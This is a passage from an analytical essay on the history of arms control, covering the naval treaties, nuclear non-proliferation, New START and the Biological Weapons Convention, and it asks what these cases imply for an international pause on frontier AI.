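The compromise provoked a backlash in Tokyo. Admiral Katō Kanji, who was unrelated to the navy minister of 1922, led a faction that demanded a clear 70%. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's support to overrule him. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound. Katō's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

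### Japan gives notice

By 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria and left the League of Nations. It demanded the same naval limit as Britain and the United States, and both refused. On 29 December it gave formal notice that it would end the Washington treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that the Japanese government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system."

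Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended the agreement for everyone, though not before 31 December 1936. Japan remained bound by the limits for two years after giving notice, and they then expired for all five members at once. The case therefore does not quite support the R Street Institute's use of it as a warning that one party can leave and build freely while its former partners remain constrained.

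Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in March 1936 that allowed for Japan's absence. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, it lowered the maximum size of battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the original five powers refused to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit returned to 16 inches.

The two years' notice gave the other powers time to respond, but the United States made limited use of it. In 1934 Congress had approved more than a hundred ships over eight years, but that programme would only bring the navy up to its treaty limits by 1942. Costlow partly blames arms control, because Congress hesitated to pay for ships that a later treaty might abolish. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion. Stimson has the stronger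 case, since the United States chose not to build many ships that the treaties allowed. By September 1941 Japan's government had concluded that the American navy would overtake its own after the following autumn, and Japan attacked that December.

### What ended the halt

The treaty collapsed because Japan left openly, not because of cheating. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Inspectors might have caught some overweight cruisers, but they could not have kept Japan in the treaty.

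Countries outside the treaty strained it, but it did not fail because too few had joined. In 1929 Germany began building the *Deutschland*, a ship that officially met the 10,000-ton limit of Versailles but carried 11-inch guns, and France responded with a new battlecruiser. In March 1935 Hitler's government announced that it was rearming, and in June Britain agreed to let Germany build a fleet up to 35% the size of its own. A growing German navy would probably have forced Britain to seek new terms before long, since Britain also had to guard its empire in Asia. But Japan had already given notice three months before Hitler's announcement, because it objected to its share relative to Britain and the United States.

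The ratios did more damage. They made agreement possible in 1922 by fixing the navies' relative sizes, but they also gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a permanent grievance. Dingman argues that years of bargaining turned fleet size into a measure of status as well as safety, so Japan demanded equality and the United States and Britain refused it. Yet Japan had accepted the same 60% ratio in 1922 and remained bound by it for over a decade.

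Control of Japanese naval policy passed to leaders with different aims. Katō Tomosaburō had valued the ratio because it also restrained the United States, which could otherwise have built far more. Maurer and Maurer show that his successors argued American industrial power would matter little if American leaders lacked the will to use it. The Depression had also weakened the financial case for restraint, because by the mid-1930s governments saw military spending as a way to revive their economies.

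Because the treaty had so few members, this change of aims in one country was decisive. When France and Italy drifted away from the later negotiations, the other three could carry on without them. But each of those three was essential, because Britain and the United States had no reason to keep limiting their fleets once Japan stopped limiting its own.

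## Nuclear weapons: limiting the number of capable states, and moving from two powers to three

The naval treaties limited the fleets of states that already had battleships. Nuclear treaties have also aimed to keep most states from getting the weapon at all. They test both parts of the claim about numbers: whether governments can confine a dangerous capability to a few states, and whether those few then find it easier to restrain themselves.

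In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the annual survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

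### A treaty with two classes of member

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to make or acquire any. In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear power and trade in the technology for it.

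Inspectors check the promise by tracking nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually contain about 90%. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a state must separate it chemically before using it in a weapon. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none is missing. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment for making it, to these states only if the IAEA can inspect how they are used.

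The treaty had a minimum participation clause, which delays entry into force until enough states, or the right ones, have joined. It required the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus any 40 others. France and China stayed out until 1992. Because the treaty was meant to limit the number of nuclear states, it could take effect without two of the five nuclear powers, as neither was likely to supply weapons to others on a scale that would ruin it. A pause on frontier AI could hardly start without two of the leading developers.

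India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that South Sudan is the only other country never to have joined. Among states that might want nuclear weapons, staying out has therefore been a good indicator of intent to build them.

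North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and broke it more successfully than any other member. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and new power plants. That deal broke down after the United States accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea left with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the required three months in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads.

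The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's acquisition of nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea, the neighbours with most to fear, still have none, and both have American protection. Each state that goes without them makes the world somewhat safer whatever North Korea does, whereas a pause might be a weakest-link good, only as effective as its least compliant state.

### The suppliers organise

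India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven countries that exported nuclear technology (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany) responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a list of goods that they would sell only to buyers who accepted inspections. By the time they published their rules in 1978, the group had 15 members. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported a lot of equipment with ordinary industrial uses for a secret weapons programme, and the group extended its controls to such goods. It has since grown to 48 governments, including China, which joined in 2004.

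A suppliers' club has its own holdout problem, because the last supplier to join can sell to every buyer the others refuse. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, in a chapter for Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), considers this obstacle real but surmountable, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group overcame it. But the group had to keep adding members because more countries learned to make the equipment. It also decides by consensus, and in 2008 its members agreed, under American pressure, to exempt India from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection. This gave India, which had built a bomb outside the NPT, access to much of the trade that the treaty offers to states that agree not to have one.

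### Two rivals with a common interest

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that nuclear restraint spread because the two superpowers acted together. Both had watched allies with nuclear weapons become harder to manage. France loosened its ties to NATO, and China broke with Moscow. But a superpower that kept its own allies from arming while its rival let others arm would have taken on the burden of enforcement and weakened its position against that rival. Each therefore had reason to restrain its own allies only if the other did the same.

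Coercing every state would have taken too many resources. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could spare the resources to coerce a few because most states complied voluntarily, in exchange for the treaty's benefits. One benefit was confidence that their neighbours would not get the bomb either.

Their data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply support the theory. An episode from 1977 shows the strength and limits of such cooperation. Soviet officials told Washington that a satellite had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Although the two governments were aiming thousands of warheads at each other, both put pressure on South Africa. It abandoned the test but went on to build its six bombs in secret.

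Historians have questioned the emphasis on troublesome allies. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Leopoldo Nuti replies that the Soviet Union worried above all about a nuclear-armed West Germany, and that the superpowers reached agreement once each could destroy the other. He adds that Cold War strategy took priority when it conflicted with non-proliferation. The United States, for example, set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

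On either account, two bitter rivals cooperated, which supports the claim that a small number of leading powers helps. But they first agreed on restraint by other countries. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, and the superpowers' own arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. A pause on frontier AI would require the leaders to stop first, so the NPT is weaker evidence that a pause is achievable than the treaty's success suggests.

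If the collusion thesis is right, non-proliferation should weaken when relations between the great powers worsen. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is already weakening it. In May 2026 the NPT's members failed to agree on a text for the third review conference in a row. No new state has tested a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since North Korea's first test, so the damage so far has been to diplomacy.

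### What if almost anyone can build a centrifuge?

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that control of technology no longer explains why so few states have the bomb. His evidence comes from the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the lighter isotope, which bombs need. Passing the gas through many centrifuges in turn raises the concentration.

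In the 1950s, enriching uranium required enormous plants that only a few countries could build. Then the United States published reports describing a simple Soviet centrifuge. American officials soon regretted letting the technology spread. Papers held by the National Security Archive show that they worried about West German and Dutch research, which was unclassified and aimed at a commercial market.

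Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's collection covers 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Fourteen of them developed, without foreign help, machines good enough for weapons. Those whose dates are known took 25 months on average to get a basic design ready for mass production. The British and American programmes each had at most 15 technical staff and took about 15 months. Britain used hi-fi amplifiers to drive its first centrifuges and hired milkmen to make parts. Australia's programme never had more than six people and took almost six years.

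About 5,000 such centrifuges can produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. They would cost about $9 million in 2012 dollars, based on the price a German firm quoted for a similar machine in 1959. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. The Soviet Union opened its first in 1957, and the United States did not learn of it for 34 years.

The best-known way the technology spread was through the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole designs from a Dutch contractor in 1975 and later sold them to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kemp thinks most accounts exaggerate the network's importance. Khan's drawings were incomplete and showed an advanced machine that was difficult to make, so they probably slowed Pakistan down. Intelligence agencies were also watching Khan, so his customers attracted attention. Much of what the United States knew about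 Libya's programme came from Libya's purchases through the network. Export controls may therefore help partly by pushing states towards suppliers whom intelligence agencies can watch. If governments shut down every such network, the next programme could be harder to find.

Kemp's conclusion that nearly any country could do this is somewhat stronger than the cases support. Most of the countries that succeeded alone were industrialised or had large scientific establishments. Libya failed despite having money and outside help. Kemp acknowledged this in MIT News' *3 Questions*, where he said that weak institutions can themselves be a barrier. Jenkins points out that Kemp does not want to abolish controls, because they slow states down and make them settle for worse machines.

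Even so, many more states could have built the bomb than did. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. In Kemp's view, most such states were content to have the option, and valued their ties with countries that oppose proliferation more than they valued a weapon. The number of nuclear states stayed low largely because governments chose to keep it low, whereas in the claim about numbers, scarcity comes first and makes agreement possible.

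Kemp, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), explains that controls weakened because "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while states' abilities have grown. A paused AI frontier would also stay fixed while becoming easier for states to reach. Advanced AI chips are far harder to make than a 1950s centrifuge, so their scarcity could last longer, but enrichment also looked like a great-power monopoly at first.

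Military attacks have had mixed results against states that keep trying to build nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria could not replace it because the technology had come from North Korea. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to making centrifuges, which other governments did not detect until after the Gulf War. An attack can end a programme that depends on imported equipment, but a state whose engineers can build their own can start again.

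### Two powers count each other's missiles

The superpowers began talks on their own arsenals in November 1969 and signed the first agreements, known as SALT I, in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side checked the other with satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. Silos and missile submarines are large enough to see from orbit, but warheads are not. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries put several on each missile. They competed in what the agreement left out, as the naval powers had when they turned from battleships to cruisers.

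The two governments agreed to closer inspection only when relations improved. In 1987 they banned a class of land-based missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to DW. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections annually. Inspectors at a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads, which gave them a good chance of catching large-scale cheating without checking every missile.

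These agreements involved two states, took specialists years of work, and required each side to let the other's inspectors into its most secret sites. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. According to The Durango Herald, when President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised to stay within the limits.

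### The third power declines

By then the United States also wanted China in any new treaty. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the world's stockpiled warheads, an average of roughly 4,000 each. China has around 620, but its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, and by about 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States.

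China has answered that the two larger powers should cut first. Its position resembles Japan's in the 1930s, but it is much further behind its rivals. A treaty that fixed present proportions would hold China to about 15% of its rivals' strength, whereas Japanese officers resented a limit of 60%. Equal limits at New START's level would instead let China build many more weapons than it has now.

Adding a third power can also make the states' goals incompatible. Suppose each state wants at least as many warheads as its rivals combined. Two states can both achieve this by holding equal numbers. Three states with arsenals A, B and C would need A ≥ B + C, B ≥ A + C and C ≥ A + B. Adding these inequalities gives A + B + C ≥ 2(A + B + C), which is possible only if all three have no warheads. A state that only wants to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack doesn't need to match its rivals'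 arsenals, so three-way limits are feasible if governments settle for that. Limits become harder if the United States plans for a war against Russia and China together.

New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its numerical limits for another year. The offer did not include inspections, according to *What comes after New START?* from Stanford's CISAC. President Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The two largest arsenals were then without any cap for the first time in more than half a century, as Keaten (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

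The day after the treaty expired, China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join negotiations "at this stage". The following week Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. By August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) was reporting that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

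On 19 November the three presidents met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but agreed to no limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable. In one small sign of movement, Xi Jinping's statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China negotiates, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But that same morning Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, around half its stockpile. As of December the United States was still not negotiating with China or Russia, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

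### Was it China, or Ukraine?

American officials named China as a main reason for letting the limits lapse. PBS reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called true arms control "impossible" without China. If that is the whole explanation, the two-power limits failed because a third power emerged.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, reached arms control agreements that left out other nuclear states. China tested its first bomb in 1964, eight years before SALT I. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union insisted on counting British and French missiles in talks with the United States, and the talks collapsed in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986, and a treaty followed the next year. Britain and France still had nuclear weapons, but the relationship between the two main parties had changed, and with it Moscow's willingness to leave the others out. Trump's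 first administration tried and failed to bring China into talks in 2020, yet Joe Biden and Putin extended New START without it a few months later.

Bad relations also explain most of what went wrong afterwards. A successor treaty would have taken years to negotiate. Under Biden, American and Russian officials met three times to discuss strategic stability, but Washington ended that dialogue when Russia invaded Ukraine. By the time New START expired in February 2026, there had been no inspections for almost six years. The two governments would probably have had no new treaty by then even if China had no nuclear weapons.

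China matters more to the failure of the one-year stopgap, since Russia had offered it and the United States let the offer lapse. Here too, the American objections were not only about China. Trump had said in January that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese." The State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, complained that New START had ignored Russia's advantage in short-range nuclear weapons, and Rubio also cited years of Russian violations, according to the news site Zeale. Either complaint would have been a reason to hesitate even if China had not been a concern.

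The two explanations are partly connected. An American government that trusted Russia would worry less about facing Russia and China at the same time, so hostility between the United States and Russia makes China's arsenal matter more to Washington. That arsenal also matters more because it has grown, from about 350 warheads when New START was extended in 2021 to about 620 now. For decades the superpowers could leave China out of their agreements because it was far behind. By the same reasoning, two governments could pause frontier AI without a third that was several years from catching up, but they could not keep the pause going for long if the third was close behind.

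A rising third power does not always make a two-power deal less attractive. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, argued that one more year of limits with Russia would have helped the United States pursue arms control with China (The Pulse of NH, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*). She also warned senators that Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits. On that view, China's build-up was a reason to keep the limits on Russia.

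## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban on a capability many states have

Biological weapons need no material as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium. Bacteria multiply in the kind of fermenter companies use to produce vaccines, and a small sample can start a large batch. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that more than 100 countries could make at least crude biological weapons.

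The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, although many states are able to make them. If agreements depend on few states having a capability, such a ban should be close to hopeless. The Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The history points mostly to causes other than the spread of the capability, which people often blame for this record.

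### A ban without inspectors

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up equipment designed to spread them in war. Whether a substance is legal depends on its purpose, a rule analysts call the general purpose criterion, so anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons plant. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this rule keeps the ban up to date, because it covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet. But an inspector who found anthrax would have to work out why it was there.

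The convention has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Cost is not an obstacle, since Djibouti's yearly share of the budget would be about $21 and Israel's about $12,000.

The convention's whole budget was just over $2.1 million in 2024, according to the introductory guide *Biological Weapons Convention*. The money pays for meetings and a support unit in Geneva. The unit began with three permanent employees, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, and in 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth.

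A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain and Russia, which hold the treaty's official papers as its depositaries, each have a veto there. Only Russia has ever lodged a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, and its proposal for an investigation won two of the council's fifteen votes.

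Since 1987 members have also had a system of annual declarations covering high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Many members don't send them, and nobody has the job of checking the ones that arrive.

### Why the United States signed anyway

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for any other country. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal because they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect the wrong people. But the weapons were not useless, since the American military had found in large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s that clouds of germs could cover enormous areas.

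Jonathan Tucker describes another motive in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Some advisers feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A nuclear-armed state had strong reason to discourage that. The prospect that many states could acquire the capability was therefore part of the case for a ban.

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and its early drafts let the UN investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and the final text left out Britain's investigation procedure. The United States accepted the omission because it had already given up its biological weapons and could still threaten nuclear retaliation.

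The same reasoning would not apply to a pause on frontier AI. A government risks little by accepting a weakly verified ban on something it considers nearly worthless. But governments consider frontier AI extremely valuable, so they would want much better evidence that a rival was complying.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons work. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat did make vaccines and drugs, but its scientists also secretly bred strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and worked on smallpox as a weapon.

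Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the organisation employed about 30,000 people at its height and that the entire Soviet programme, including the military's own laboratories, employed about 60,000. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was designed to make 300 tonnes of anthrax in under eight months if war came. Historians have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but not that the programme was vast.

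The clearest outward sign came from Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where anthrax spores escaped into the air from a military laboratory on 2 April 1979. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. The United States had no right to send inspectors, and some American scientists found the meat explanation believable.

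The biologist Matthew Meselson was one of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

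Defectors did more than satellites to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. In January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in April 1992, and in May he publicly blamed the military for the Sverdlovsk deaths. Alibek defected later that year.

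The Soviet Union, and then Russia, violated the convention for at least 17 years. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States, all nuclear powers and founders of the treaty, agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits soon stalled, and the reciprocal inspections failed even though only three governments were involved. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and when Russian experts toured plants owned by Pfizer, the American drug industry worried about its secrets.

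### The 2001 protocol, and its successors

By then other members wanted inspections too. In 1995 they began to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have made routine visits to those sites and investigated suspected violations. By spring 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages.

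On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the convention's proposed inspection protocol. He argued that the inspections were too weak to catch a cheat but intrusive enough to expose defence work and companies' confidential information. Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed some of that defence work. American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see how easily others could do it, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials said the projects were defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

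The talks collapsed, although most other governments, including the European Union's members, had been willing to continue. China later said it regretted the failure. Some developing countries had disliked parts of the draft, especially its treatment of export controls, so it might have run into trouble anyway. But one government's refusal was enough to end the talks, and that government would have been a party to any agreement among the leading powers.

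Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of their report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The remaining text includes some of the oldest disputes, such as the one over trade in biological equipment. Importing countries want to challenge suppliers that refuse to sell to them, while exporters want to keep the final say. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this question as still deeply contested.

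The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and the next review conference in 2027. Members have broadly agreed that the conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, so even success would not bring inspections soon. They still disagree about the new group's task. In February the United States wanted it to concentrate on the ban itself and the duty to destroy stockpiles, while others also wanted to verify the promises about peaceful trade. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal in December "the whole process risks imploding."

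The convention's large membership makes agreement harder, because the group decides by consensus and any of 189 governments can block a decision. The objections in recent sessions came from Iran and Russia, and in August the United States resisted several passages that nearly everyone else accepted. A smaller treaty would leave out Iran, but it could hardly leave out Russia or the United States.

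### Did the spread of the capability doom the treaty?

When the convention opened for signature, few states had offensive biological programmes. The United States, Britain and Canada had ended theirs, and the only very large programme known to have been running was the Soviet Union's. A treaty limited to the three depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, would still have covered the worst violator, the Soviet Union, and all of its laboratories.

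Smaller countries later violated the ban too. South Africa, a member, began a secret programme in 1981. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention, produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. These cases give the usual reading some support, since neither country was a great power and both managed to start. But over 100 countries could probably have done the same, and public lists of suspected programmes in the 1990s named only about ten countries. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, considers it an underlying success that these weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. Nixon's doubts about the weapons' usefulness also explain some of the restraint.

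The difficulty of acquiring skill may explain some of it too. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons makers depend on practical experience, which is much harder to acquire than equipment or published methods. If she is right, fewer states could quickly make an effective weapon than counts of capable states suggest.

The spread of civilian biology made cheating easier to hide. Biopreparat could pass as a drug company because real drug companies use similar equipment. But this cover depended on the size of the civilian industry inside the suspected country, so the Soviet Union would have had it even if no other country had fermenters.

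The best comparison is with chemical weapons. Chemical factories are at least as widespread as biological ones, and many use ingredients that could also go into nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, nevertheless has real inspections and more members than the Biological Weapons Convention.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
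| Notable states outside | Egypt, Israel, Syria | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| Permanent staff | 4 | about 500 |
| Routine inspections | none | military sites and civilian factories |
| Most serious known breach | Soviet programme, 1975–1992 | Syrian attacks after it joined in 2013 |

Members of the chemical treaty declare factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit a sample of them each year. Under a procedure called managed access, factory staff can cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to the inspection. A member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so. Inspectors also watched governments destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a task that ended in 2023.

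The inspections have limits. Syria kept part of its arsenal and used it, and Britain found that Russian agents had poisoned a former spy in 2018 with a nerve agent. Still, international investigators could document the Syrian attacks, whereas the Soviet Union could deny its biological programme for over a decade.

The chemical treaty partly works even though many states can make chemical weapons, so the spread of a technology does not by itself make verification impossible. Chemical weapons are easier to verify than biological ones partly because an army needs tonnes of chemical agent, which leaves purchases and stocks to check, while a laboratory can regrow bacteria from a frozen sample. It also helped that diplomats finished the chemical treaty in 1992, soon after Moscow and Washington had accepted inspections of their missiles, and that the chemical industry backed it.

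### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a more general explanation of such failures. States fear secret cheating, but a suspected state could dispel the fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that it usually refuses, even when it is complying, because inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy.

In their model, one state might arm and a rival monitors it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ (lambda). Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught and punished. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ (tau). A deal saves the two states S in total, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. If one ignores the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can deter cheating when

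(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that the rival finds out, times the reward the cheat would then lose. The right side is the expected gain from trying to cheat, minus the cost of the attempt. With S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the rival must detect at least 39% of failed attempts if an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and at least 94% if that probability is 0.2.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because more openness gives the rival more information that it could use in a war or an arms race. Suppose that anything above 60% detection would reveal so much that the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. Detection between 39% and 60% could then support a deal on the slower weapon, but no level could support one on the faster weapon. Coe and Vaynman show that without this transparency-security trade-off, some level of monitoring would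 always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

In this model, a deal can be impossible even with only two states. Mahley described the same situation when he complained that the 2001 draft protocol offered both too little detection and too much exposure.

One of the article's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had used inspections to contact people plotting a coup. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

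The trade-off can also become milder. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Under the 1987 missile treaty, a sensor at a factory gate instead showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type and little else. The two sides accepted that they might miss some cheating in return for protecting other secrets.

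### Technologies that look the same in civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, build on this argument but put more weight on the technology itself. They ask how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply armed forces and the economy depend on it. States need closer inspections when the uses look alike, and those inspections expose more secrets when the technology is widely used. Where both conditions hold, they predict a "dead zone" in which arms control fails.

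They examined 24 technologies, from machine guns to satellites. Battleships were widely useful but easy to recognise, so the naval powers could rely on spies. Nuclear plants can serve civilian or military purposes, but they sit apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could tolerate inspectors there. Modern biotechnology falls in the dead zone, along with drones and cyber weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there, and they consider it flawed because it has verification problems.

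Their most useful case for judging how much the number of states matters is the talks on anti-satellite weapons. Only the United States and the Soviet Union took part, yet they failed three times to reach an agreement between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so Moscow wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Hostility alone doesn't explain the first failure, because the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979.

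The theory explains the difference between chemical and biological weapons less well. Vaynman and Volpe describe both as having narrow military roles and being related to civilian technology used throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as a case where states can overcome the problem, and biotechnology since 1953 as one where they cannot. The physical differences between nerve gas and germs seem to explain at least as much as their two categories do.

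### What the theories imply for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The same model might plan deliveries or select targets, and an inspector would need access to its inner workings to tell which. Governments would refuse that access because AI will be used throughout both armies and economies.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* doesn't discuss AI, but its reasoning is nearly as discouraging when applied to AI models. A model is a file that someone can copy and move in secret, so detection would require very intrusive searches. The weights are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. If a limit depended on examining every model, probably no level of inspection could detect violations without exposing too much.

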